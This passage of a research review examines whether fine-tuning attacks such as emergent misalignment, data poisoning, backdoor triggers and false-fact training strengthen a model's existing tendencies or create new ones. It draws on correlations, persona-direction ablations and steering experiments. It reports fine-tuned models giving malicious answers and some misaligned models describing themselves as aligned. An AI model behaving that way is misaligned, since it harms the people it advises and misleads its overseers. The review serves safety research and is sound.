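| Having had enough of a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |

The pre-trained model did worst on the last two questions, and fine-tuning did the least damage there. Across all 24 questions in this run, the correlation between the pre-trained and final scores is −0.11. One run on so few questions is weak evidence, but it shows that the correlation in a single run can be well below the average of 0.28.

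The correlation could also arise because some questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. A question about quick money is more likely to get bad advice than one about dinner guests, so two unrelated models might well show a correlation of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned models with a pre-trained model from another family. If that correlation were just as high, the original one would have little to do with what the starting model in particular had learned.

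They got better predictions from the model's activations. They recorded the activations for each question before narrow fine-tuning, measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict the final harmlessness score. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores (the cross-validated R²). For a model trained on financial advice and tested on everyday questions, the typical error fell from 26.5 points to about 20. Activations from the pre-trained and instruct models worked about equally well.

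But activations also encode a question's topic. The regression may have learned that questions on certain topics get worse answers after this kind of training, which someone could perhaps predict from the wording alone. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores 200 times and never got predictions as good, so chance does not explain the result. A fairer comparison would be a regression on a text representation from an unrelated model.

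Zhang and colleagues argue that the starting model can't be the whole cause. If it were, fine-tuning the same instruct model on different narrow datasets would give nearly the same score for each question, and it did not. Some questions tended to score relatively well whatever the dataset, but the questions that suffered most varied. This variation is stronger evidence than a difference in overall scores, because a stronger version of the same effect could lower all the scores together. The results support the argument, but they don't show that training created new behaviour, because different datasets could strengthen different tendencies that the model already had.

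The study's results on one dataset fit amplification better. A model fine-tuned on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a help forum still became more harmful on unrelated questions, though less so than one fine-tuned on the most downvoted answers. The model is unlikely to have learned harmful advice from good chemistry answers. Fine-tuning may instead have weakened its earlier safety training and allowed older behaviour to return.

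Measurements of the starting model predicted how activations would move better than they predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. Questions with greater overlap later had activations that moved more in the same directions as those of the training prompts. In a middle layer, a curve fitted to this relationship accounted for 84% of the variation on average, compared with 3% when they measured overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for 26%. Like the tangent kernel, this overlap measures which prompts the model treats as similar, and a model can treat two prompts as similar without yet responding harmfully to either.

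### Facts the model half knew

Checking whether a model ever gives the right answer is a more direct measure of what it already has. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used this measure to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learns biomedical codes. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, gives each term an identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Before training the model, the researchers asked it for each identifier 50 times with random sampling. If at least one answer was right, they counted the fact as latent knowledge, even if the model's usual answer was wrong.

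Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 Gene Ontology terms and tested it on others. It got 379 of the untrained terms wrong at the start, and answered 22 of these (5.8%) correctly at some point during 20 passes through the training data. Most of the 22 were among the only 40 untrained terms of which the model had latent knowledge, meaning that it half knew them. After adjusting for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature, they estimated a hazard ratio of 13.67, meaning that the model learned terms it had latent knowledge of at nearly 14 times the rate of the rest. With only 22 successes, the 95% interval was wide, from 4.4 to 42.6.

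This was ordinary fine-tuning, and nobody was trying to change the model's answers to the untrained terms. The results suggest that training brought out what was already there, but random fluctuation could produce much the same pattern, because a term counted as a success if the model got it right after any of the 20 passes. If fine-tuning only shifts the probabilities at random, the terms most likely to become correct are those whose right answer already ranked near the top. The model also got some terms wrong that it had previously got right. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it answered correctly at the start, 24 became wrong at least once, and this was much more likely for untrained terms than for trained ones.

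*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives direct evidence of such fluctuation. The experiment tracked the probability that a model would name particular animals while it was fine-tuned on data that favoured none of them. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 across 40 cases in one setting and 0.87 across 60 in another. Part of this comes from measuring in probabilities. If every animal's log-odds change by 0.2, one that starts at 0.1% moves by about 0.02 percentage points and one that starts at 10% by about 1.8. These are the largest correlations in any of the studies discussed here, even though the training had no target. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi would need a control model fine-tuned on unrelated text to rule out fluctuation as an explanation for the Gene Ontology result.

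Latent knowledge predicted learning less strongly for facts the model was trained on. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a similar vocabulary for signs of disease. The model knew 2.8% of these terms at the start and 71.9% at the end. It learned 98.4% of the terms it had latent knowledge of, in 2.9 passes on average, and 69.7% of the others, in 11.4 passes. The hazard ratio was about 2.7, compared with 13.67 for untrained facts.

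These percentages imply that only about 8% of the terms had latent knowledge, so roughly nine in ten of the facts the model learned were ones it had never produced in 50 tries. The model could still have had some latent knowledge of these facts, since an answer with a probability of 1% has a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 samples. But it seems very unlikely that the model partly knew hundreds of arbitrary seven-digit codes. Latent knowledge made learning faster and more complete, but direct training also taught the model most of the other facts. This suggests that training can create something new in a model, though it more easily strengthens what the model already has.

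### When surprising text has more effect

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. They taught language models odd new facts, one at a time, and measured how much each one affected what the models wrote about other topics. After training on a text that ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion, a model was more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin or polluted water.

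The experiment used 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "electrician" or "haggis". The texts included plain facts, fantastical stories and scrambled words. For each text, Sun and colleagues first recorded the probability the model gave to the keyword at its place in the text. They then trained the model on 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, in which one example was the text and the other seven were ordinary training data. Their priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over a set of related prompts such as "The color of sand typically is".

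The lower a keyword's starting probability, the more the keyword spilled over. Keywords with a starting probability below about one in a thousand caused clear spillover, and those above it caused very little. The pattern held in versions of PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. The keyword's probability was the best of eight predictors, ahead of measures such as the text's length and readability, though Sun and colleagues show the correlation coefficients only in charts. One of the researchers writes in a blog post, *What happens when LLMs learn new things*, that many of the other predictors had small or moderate correlations.

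The score is a ratio, so a word that starts out rare can get a large score from a small absolute rise. Going from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a hundredfold increase, while going from 10% to 50% is only fivefold. This could distort comparisons between keywords. It can't explain the pattern within a single keyword, though, because the 110 texts about "vermilion" share the same test prompts and starting model, so their scores have the same denominators. Sun and colleagues plotted each keyword separately and found the relationship in these plots too.

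Another possible explanation is that surprising texts require more learning. Raising a keyword's probability from one in 100,000 to one half takes a shift of 11.5 in log-odds, whereas raising it from one in ten takes 2.2. A larger shift might also change more of the model's other predictions. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing memorisation and spillover during the first five training steps. The two rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, so the researchers consider the mechanism unknown. They also found that undoing the largest 8% of parameter changes in PaLM-2 cut spillover by a median of 96% while the model still remembered the text.

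Sun and colleagues tested whether low probability causes spillover by rewriting 48 texts so that the keyword was less surprising. For example, one text claimed that a ripe banana is vermilion, and the new version described a bright red-orange colour before naming it. The rewriting reduced the median priming score by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama. Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean, because they had chosen the four texts with the most spillover for each keyword. But two other kinds of rewriting reduced spillover less, which suggests that this kind had an effect of its own. However, it also added related words, so it changed more than the keyword's probability.

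Whether this result counts against amplification depends on which behaviour the claim is about. The predictor is the probability of "vermilion" in the training text, but the behaviour that changed is calling sand vermilion. A test of amplification would compare prompts by how likely "vermilion" was after each one before training, whereas the priming score averages over the prompts. The result therefore doesn't contradict the cipher correlation, but it does refute the idea that a training text has the most effect when the model already agrees with it.

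It also counts against the claim that training only strengthens behaviour the model shows at a measurable rate, because the new word often replaced an answer the model had been confident about, such as grey for sand. As with the Latin trigger, though, the new behaviour was made from parts the model already had. The spillover followed the model's existing categories. For example, a text about vermilion affected prompts about colours much more than prompts about jobs or countries.

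The forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts* also found a negative relationship between a model's initial belief in a statement and the change after training. It fine-tuned two Llama-3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for instance that a new dwarf planet had been discovered in 2024. A probe, which estimates from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true, measured belief in related statements before and after training. Among statements that should have become more believable, those that started low rose most, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between starting value and change. The correlation for their negations was −0.39. A third of the 360 measurements were on unrelated statements, which showed no clear trend.

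Measurement noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because the unrelated statements showed no trend. Compression towards the middle is more plausible. After training, the probe separated obviously true statements from obviously false ones less well, and related beliefs moved towards the middle from both ends. In the larger model, the related statements that should have gained support lost a little on average for two of the three false claims. Compression would give a negative correlation even if the model had not inferred what the false claim implied. The false claims themselves gained support in every case. In the larger model, two rose from 0.40 and 0.85 to 0.94, as expected if training brought each claim to a similar level wherever it started, but the third rose only from 0.09 to 0.47.

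### Which images are easy to poison

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied real attacks that try to make a classifier give one chosen photograph a particular wrong label. The attacker alters 1% of the training images too slightly for a person to notice and leaves their labels correct. These attacks often work, but their success depends heavily on which photograph the attacker chooses.

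Xu and colleagues suspected that the photographs easiest to attack are those the model was never sure how to label. They trained a classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images from 100 random starting points, for 40 passes each. For each photograph, they recorded the share of the 4,000 checkpoints that labelled it correctly, which they call its ergodic prediction accuracy. They then took the 50 photographs with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes, and attacked each one towards all nine wrong labels, with eight random starts for each label, making 72,000 attacks. For photographs of planes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the low-accuracy group and 47% on the high-accuracy group.

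The low-accuracy group includes photographs that the clean model already mislabels, sometimes with the label the attacker wants, but the gap remains without them. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used only photographs that every clean model labelled correctly at the end of training. An attack called bullseye polytope succeeded on 95% of the low-accuracy group and 50% of the high-accuracy group.

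Across 200 randomly chosen photographs of planes, the correlation between accuracy during clean training and attack success was −0.511 for bullseye polytope and −0.144 for the other main attack, gradient matching. The second correlation is very weak, with a 95% interval from about −0.28 to −0.01. Gradient matching succeeds so often when the attacker alters 1% of the training data that there is little variation to predict. Differences between photographs were clearer with fewer poisoned images. For dogs, altering 1% of the training data gave success rates of 96% on high-accuracy photographs and 99% on low-accuracy ones, while altering 0.1% gave 26% on high-accuracy photographs and 66% on low-accuracy ones.

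The negative sign means that a firmly established correct label is hard to displace. This is different from amplifying the wrong label, although if the model wavers on a photograph, it will often have given the wrong labels some probability at some point. Xu and colleagues report two results that bear more directly on the wrong label, and they support different conclusions.

In the experiments where the attacker could affect only the classifier's last layer, attacks did succeed more often when the starting model gave the attacker's target label a higher probability. For bullseye polytope, this probability averaged 4.3% before successful attacks and 0.1% before failed ones. For a weaker attack, the averages were 14.2% and 1.2%. But as with the Infusion image attack, the same difference would appear if attacks raised the target label's log-odds by the same amount every time, because a label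 that starts with a higher probability needs a smaller increase to become the top prediction.

When Xu and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch, the finished clean model's confidence told them almost nothing. They compared two groups of plane photographs that it labelled correctly with near certainty:

| Accuracy during clean training | Final confidence in "plane" | Attacks that produced "bird" |
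|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 99.85% | 47% |
| 92.5% | 99.99% | 91% |

In the second group, the nine wrong labels had a combined probability of about one in ten thousand, yet the attack still installed "bird" nine times out of ten. This is some evidence against amplification, if amplification means that likelier targets gain more easily. The attack possibly succeeded because each attacked network is trained from a new random start, so the state of one finished clean network matters less than how reliably such networks learn the photograph.

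Even accuracy during training did not always predict how easily a photograph could be poisoned. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, photographs with low accuracy were sometimes the most difficult to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model had too few images of each class to learn them properly, which made its changing predictions uninformative. They also calculated the size of the single training step that would produce the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, this step was smaller for the easiest wrong label than for the hardest in eight of the ten classes.

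### Shifts measured after training

Some studies use directions in a model's activations to predict its behaviour. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to character traits such as being evil. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) applies their method to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations on its responses along the evil direction. Models with larger shifts showed more evil behaviour. Training examples written in an evil character produced much larger shifts than examples that only gave incorrect advice.

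This kind of correlation does not show that the model had the trait before training. The same training causes both the shift and the behaviour, so they should rise together whether training strengthened an existing trait or created a new one. The two measurements may also overlap. If each model processes its own replies, a model that has started to write evil replies will have activations typical of evil text because it is processing evil text. The correlation would then show that the direction is a good detector of evil text, but not where the behaviour came from.

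Some of the shift may be unrelated to the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. On 50 neutral prompts, all of them had moved partly in the same direction away from the original model. This common drift made up about 52% of the length of each shift. If two shifts were otherwise unrelated, the drift alone would give them a cosine similarity of about 0.52², or 0.27. Even models with opposite traits had moved in broadly similar directions. Researchers who measure one trait direction after one kind of fine-tuning could therefore mistake this drift for an effect of the trait.

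Researchers can avoid part of the problem by finding the trait directions before fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this by contrasting prompts that tell the starting model to show a trait with prompts that tell it to do the opposite. Pushing activations along these directions changed what the model wrote, so they were working directions in the sense used earlier. This is evidence that the model already represented the traits before fine-tuning. Tracking the model's position along these directions at later checkpoints is useful for detecting problems early, but it isn't further evidence about the starting model.

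Predictions made before any training avoid the circularity, but they may succeed because of the data rather than the starting model. A dataset full of malicious replies will probably produce a malicious model whether the malice was latent or new. Without running the model or looking inside it, the forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure. Its forecasts were well above chance on a benchmark of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To show that the starting model matters, a study has to keep the dataset fixed and compare models, behaviours or questions that differ before training.

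### Comparing the results

The coefficients are not on a common scale, and their signs depend on what each study measured:

| Study | Measured before training | Measured afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-trained model's harmlessness on a question | Harmlessness on the same question | r about 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations on a question | Harmlessness on the same question | R² of 0.22 to 0.52 |
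| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Any correct answer in 50 | Whether an untrained fact becomes correct | Hazard ratio 13.67 |
| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Any correct answer in 50 | Whether a trained fact becomes correct | Hazard ratio 2.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Keyword's probability in the new text | Relative rise on related prompts | Negative |
| *What happens when you train models on false facts* | Belief in a related statement | Change in that belief | Rank correlations of −0.67 and −0.39 |
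| Xu and colleagues | Accuracy during clean training | Success of a poisoning attack | r of −0.144 and −0.511 |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues measured the final level of a behaviour, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured whether it crossed a threshold. The studies of surprising text and false facts measured how much it changed. Suppose two behaviours start with log-odds of −6 and −1, and training adds 4 to the first and 2 to the second. They end at −2 and +1, or probabilities of 12% and 73%. The behaviour that started out more likely is still more likely, and only it passes 50%, so a study of final levels or successes would find that starting strength helps. From the same results, a study of changes in log-odds would find that training had twice as much effect on the behaviour that started out less likely.

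The cipher correlations of 0.359 and 0.650 concern changes, so the positive results here support them less than they seem to. Starting strength can help a behaviour reach a threshold even when an attack strengthens weak behaviours more than strong ones. The threshold may be what matters to an attacker who only needs the behaviour to appear, but it can mislead someone asking whether training creates or amplifies behaviour.

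Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about attacks, but only for image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues come close to a fine-tuning attack on a language model, since a real attacker could use the same harmful examples, but the link they found to the pre-trained model is weak. The false-fact experiments also resemble a fine-tuning attack, though one that uses a very large number of documents. Sun and colleagues used a method close to data poisoning, although they did not intend it as an attack. When they inserted a text only once every 20 batches, or one example in 160, three appearances were enough to produce the link between surprise and spillover. The Gene Ontology result is the furthest from an attack, because it concerns facts that nobody was trying to teach.

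Most of these studies measured their predictors without changing them. Sun and colleagues changed theirs by editing the text to make a keyword less surprising, and the spillover fell. But even they left the starting model unchanged.

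## Removing or adding an internal direction

Correlations can't show what an attack depends on, so some researchers change the starting model itself. In an ablation experiment, they block an internal direction the model already has and see whether the attack still works. In the reverse experiment, they add the same direction to a model that nobody has attacked. If blocking the direction makes the attack fail, and adding it produces the attacker's behaviour without further training, that is much stronger evidence for amplification than a correlation.

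In July 2026, a study of one language model got both results. These results don't rule out new learning, because training can give a model a new way to activate something it already had.

### How to block or add a direction

Let h be the list of a model's activations at one layer and u a direction of length 1. The product u · h measures how much of h lies along u, and blocking the direction subtracts that part:

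h → h − (u · h)u

If h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then u · h is 2.6, and the result is (1.44, −1.08), which has nothing left along u. To block a subspace, the researcher does the same for several directions at right angles to each other. Adding a direction looks like this:

h → h + αsu

Here s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α scales the added vector relative to s. At α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation.

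Researchers should find the direction before the attack. If they find it by comparing the model before and after the attack, the training may have created it.

Both experiments also need a matched random control. Models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so features share directions, and removing almost any subspace loses some information. The researcher repeats the removal with the same number of random directions at the same layers, and repeats the addition with a random direction of the same length. If the random versions work just as well, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction.

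### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

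Emergent misalignment is a good test case because the training data never demonstrate the broad behaviour, so it must have another source. An attacker could also exploit it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that someone could poison a model with data that look merely incorrect and would therefore pass a filter for malicious content.

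Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the source of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation using a few features from a set of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for some of its pre-training text, then checked which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

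Their explanation is that fine-tuning amplifies behaviour the model already has. Pre-training teaches the model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Imitating a bad character makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more likely, so training strengthens that character, including its other habits. Soligo and colleagues later argued that this broad solution also fits the data better and is more stable than a narrow one, according to a summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026).

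Wang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning only removes a model's safety training and lets older behaviour return. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The loss of safety training therefore can't fully explain the misalignment.

However, the method could hardly have found a new feature. An autoencoder trained on the original model represents a fine-tuned one using features learned from the original, so anything new would appear as a mixture of those features or as unexplained error. Wang and colleagues also identified the important features after the fine-tuning.

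### Directions fixed before the attack

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided the second problem by extracting the directions first. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a finished chat model, wrote a reply to a question under neutral instructions. It then processed the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a careful speaker. Since the words of the reply were identical, the difference in activations came from the description.

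Nadaf did this for questions about medicine, finance, sports and code. The four topics gave similar results, with subspaces from different topics overlapping by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces. Directions for writing style were even more consistent across topics, but only about 18% of the persona subspace lay within the style subspace. For the interventions, Nadaf used up to four persona directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, at each of three middle layers.

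Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while blocking the persona directions, lifted the block after training, and had another language model judge the answers to a wide range of questions. In separate runs, Nadaf applied the block to the weight updates, so the matrices that write into the activations could not change along those directions.

| What Nadaf did during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
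|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| Blocked the persona directions in the activations | 0.0% |
| Blocked random directions in the activations | 27.5% |
| Trained only two types of weight matrix | 26.7% |
| Same, with no weight updates along the persona directions | 26.6% |
| Same, with weight updates only along the persona directions | 11.5% |

Each of the first three rows pools 2,100 answers from three training runs. The block still worked after a second pass through the data, when the rate of the behaviour was 0.02% with the block and 25.3% without it. It also worked when the training data contained reckless advice about extreme sports.

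Adding the directions had the opposite effect. Nadaf pushed the untouched model's activations along the leading persona direction at each of the three layers. Misaligned answers rose from 0.3% at a dose of 0.15 to 5.6% at 0.2, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.3, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random push of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At a dose of 0.5, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent.

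So the model already had the behaviour before the attack, in the sense that it had working internal directions it could turn into a fluent, malicious answer. This is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because the directions came from instructions that described a reckless speaker, and pushing the model along them may work much like asking it to play one.

Training can activate a direction without writing to it, so the weight results need not contradict the rest. If training changes what earlier layers compute, existing weights in later layers can turn that change into activity along the persona directions. Nadaf similarly holds that the model expresses the persona through a small subspace of the activations, which training reaches indirectly. The two sets of experiments are not perfectly comparable, since the activation experiments trained seven types of weight matrix and the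 weight experiments trained only two.

### What else the block removed

The block also stopped the model from learning to give risky financial advice. Without it, 90% of the answers to test questions on finance were bad in the intended way, and with it none were. The 0% result therefore doesn't answer Nadaf's question of why a narrow lesson spreads, because the blocked model hadn't learned the lesson.

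Part of this collapse comes from the scoring. Nadaf used the same alignment score for both results, so a block that raises the score on all questions will also make the narrow behaviour disappear. Nadaf also suggests that being a reckless adviser in one field may be part of the character the directions represent. The block could instead have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, but no experiment tested this.

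Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did separate the two. They picked 20 autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and suppress misalignment, then added a penalty to the training loss whenever fine-tuning pushed those features towards misalignment. Across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty cut broad misalignment by 93%, while the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad legal advice, declined by only about 4%. Penalising random features reduced misalignment much less or not at all. Because they chose the features by comparing the original model with one already fine-tuned into misalignment, the result is weaker evidence about the starting model, but it does suggest that the collapse in Nadaf's experiment was avoidable.

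Casademunt and colleagues had also blocked directions during training in 2025, using a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. According to Nadaf, it reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold, but it also found its directions by comparison with a misaligned model that had already finished training.

The model may also have learned to give bad advice in a way that works only while the persona directions are blocked, in which case lifting the block before the test could have restored its usual caution. Developers sometimes use a related effect on purpose by adding an unwanted trait's direction during fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model's own weights then don't have to shift towards the trait, so the trait is weaker once developers stop adding the direction. Testing Nadaf's model with the block still on would show whether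 it had learned to give bad advice.

Steering a model away from a misalignment persona direction during fine-tuning can make it more misaligned. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered two Qwen2.5 models this way while fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the smaller one, while steering with random directions never raised it. Training probably counteracts the steering. When Drake and Eberstadt instead removed the direction, as Nadaf did, misalignment fell.

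They also found that an attack does not always activate a direction the model has. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same insecure code in two ways. Training a small set of added weights, a common method called LoRA, activated the persona and produced 3.4% misaligned answers. Training all the weights produced 0.3% and, in the instruction-tuned model, moved the activations the opposite way.

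Nadaf's random control also has a weakness. Four random directions carry on average 4/5,120, or less than 0.1%, of an activation's squared length, and the persona directions carry much more. Blocking the random directions may therefore have had no effect because the model hardly used them. A fairer control would block directions that are as active as the persona directions but unrelated to character. Nadaf also drew the random subspace only once, and all the results come from a single model.

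### The first-step forecast

Nadaf also asked how early in training the model starts to become misaligned. For each test question, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer with an aligned one of similar length. The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, so it rises as the misaligned answer becomes relatively more likely. Nadaf calculated how much the first training step on insecure code should raise the margin on each question, then trained the model and measured how the margin changed.

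The forecast correlated strongly with the actual change across 75 groups of questions, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.80 at six points in training, the last after 375 steps. Most of the change came early. The average margin had risen by 37.4 nats after 20 steps and by 39.5 nats at the end.

But most of what the forecast captured was unrelated to insecure code. Forecasts from the security-course version of the same code correlated at 0.99 with those from the insecure version, and predicted the results of training on insecure code nearly as well. Some questions have margins that are easy to move. Training on the security-course version also raised the margin, by 35.0 nats, so only about a ninth of the rise from training on insecure code depended on the apparent intention behind the code. A first training step on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than a first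 step on insecure code did.

Intention had a small but consistent effect on the forecast, which was larger for the insecure version in 69% of the question groups, and by about 7% on average. The models' answers did not show this difference. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the security-course version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. A prediction from the starting model can be accurate without measuring anything specific to the attack, as with the correlations between questions and pre-trained models in earlier studies.

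### Where persona directions come from

Nadaf used a finished chat model, so the directions could have come from the developers' later training, which teaches a model how a good assistant differs from a bad one. The directions partly overlap with a known direction for the assistant's usual character (cosine 0.57). Removing that overlap before applying the block still gave 0% misalignment, so the overlap doesn't explain the result, but this test doesn't show where the directions came from.

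Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a partial answer from other models. They extracted directions for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pre-training. The earliest copies can't follow an instruction to be evil, so they had the model continue a story about a character called Alex who wants to cause harm, and another about a harmless Alex. The direction is the difference between the activations for the two stories.

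In OLMo-3, an evil direction that could steer the model appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, about as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work. Adding this early direction to the finished chat model also made it more evil. So, at least in OLMo-3, assistant training didn't create the direction, and it would already be present before a fine-tuning attack.

The direction kept changing, however. The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training. That is far more similar than two random directions would be, but adding an early direction would still mostly move the model's activations in directions other than the final one. In a second model, Apertus-8B, directions for evil taken from before the last part of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished chat model. So a model can have a direction for a trait early on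 and still be learning the version that later training will use. An attacker who poisons pre-training data acts while these directions are forming, and might shape them instead of strengthening a finished one.

### From old features to new behaviour

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to trace the persona features back to particular kinds of text (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They first repeated the earlier autoencoder experiments on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), and weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening one assistant feature in a misaligned Llama model reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%, which suggests that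 the misalignment came partly from weakened features, not only from amplified ones.

In Gemma 3 27B, adding one jailbreak feature produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. But only a fifth of the features selected as promising caused misalignment when added, and how much fine-tuning had amplified a feature did not predict how strongly adding it caused misalignment. Features picked at random from the 200 that grew most almost never caused misalignment, so a feature can evidently grow during an attack without causing the result.

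Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated 23 of the effective features. They used this collection as a substitute for the models' training data, which are secret. The search found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking commentary. If fine-tuning on bad advice works by strengthening these features, fine-tuning on these documents might have the same effect.

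Training on the raw documents increased 21 of the 23 features but often made the models write something like web text instead of answering. Training on a cleaned-up version, with a matching question for each document, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers, which a language model wrote using the same documents as inspiration, produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers and few incoherent ones. Questions and answers inspired by random documents had a weaker effect.

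The failure doesn't refute amplification, because the human-written text may have been in the wrong format for a chat model. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the format or the machine-written wording made the difference. They think fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the assistant role. If so, the persona already existed, but fine-tuning may have created its link to the assistant role, as with the Latin trigger.

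### When the old direction is necessary

If a researcher blocked everything that the Latin-trigger model uses to write French, the backdoor would fail. Pushing the clean model towards French would make it write French. Both results would look like evidence of amplification, although the clean model had no link between the three trigger words and French. Showing that the backdoor depends on a direction the model already had does not show how the attack came to activate that direction.

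A small calculation shows why the usual experiments can't tell the difference. Let m be the activity along a persona direction, and suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −6 + 2m. On an ordinary question, m equals some connection strength w. In one model an attack raises w from 0.5 to 3, and in another from 0 to 3:

| | Old connection strengthened | New connection formed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before the attack | 0.7% | 0.2% |
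| After the attack | 50% | 50% |
| After the attack, direction blocked | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| No attack, activity along the direction pushed up to 3 | 50% | 50% |

The two cases differ only in the starting value of w, so the researcher has to examine what moves the activations along the direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a method that inserts the outputs of individual attention heads (components that move information between words) from a fine-tuned model into the original model's computation and measures how far each one moves the activations along the misalignment direction. If the same heads already do this in the original model when it answers the same questions, the attack strengthened an existing pathway. If they do it only after fine-tuning, the pathway is probably new.

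Another check is to compare the pattern of answers across prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on insecure code and found that they gave their most evil answers to prompts that the original models represented as similar to the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.75, compared with −0.08 when Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil. Fine-tuning had evidently done more than switch the models to a general evil character. Nadaf could run a similar check by choosing a dose that gives the same overall rate as fine-tuning, then comparing the two models question by question.

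The persona may not be the same in every attack. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from several fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of about −0.04. Blocking the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while blocking the insecure-code direction in the same model raised them to 15.3%. Nadaf's finding of strong agreement between three fine-tuned models is compatible with these results, because all three had learned from bad advice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) also reports that some misaligned models describe themselves as aligned, which would not be expected if every attack produced a single evil persona.

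### When the block fails

A block can fail even if the attack created nothing new, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment shows. Their penalty worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually returned with more training.

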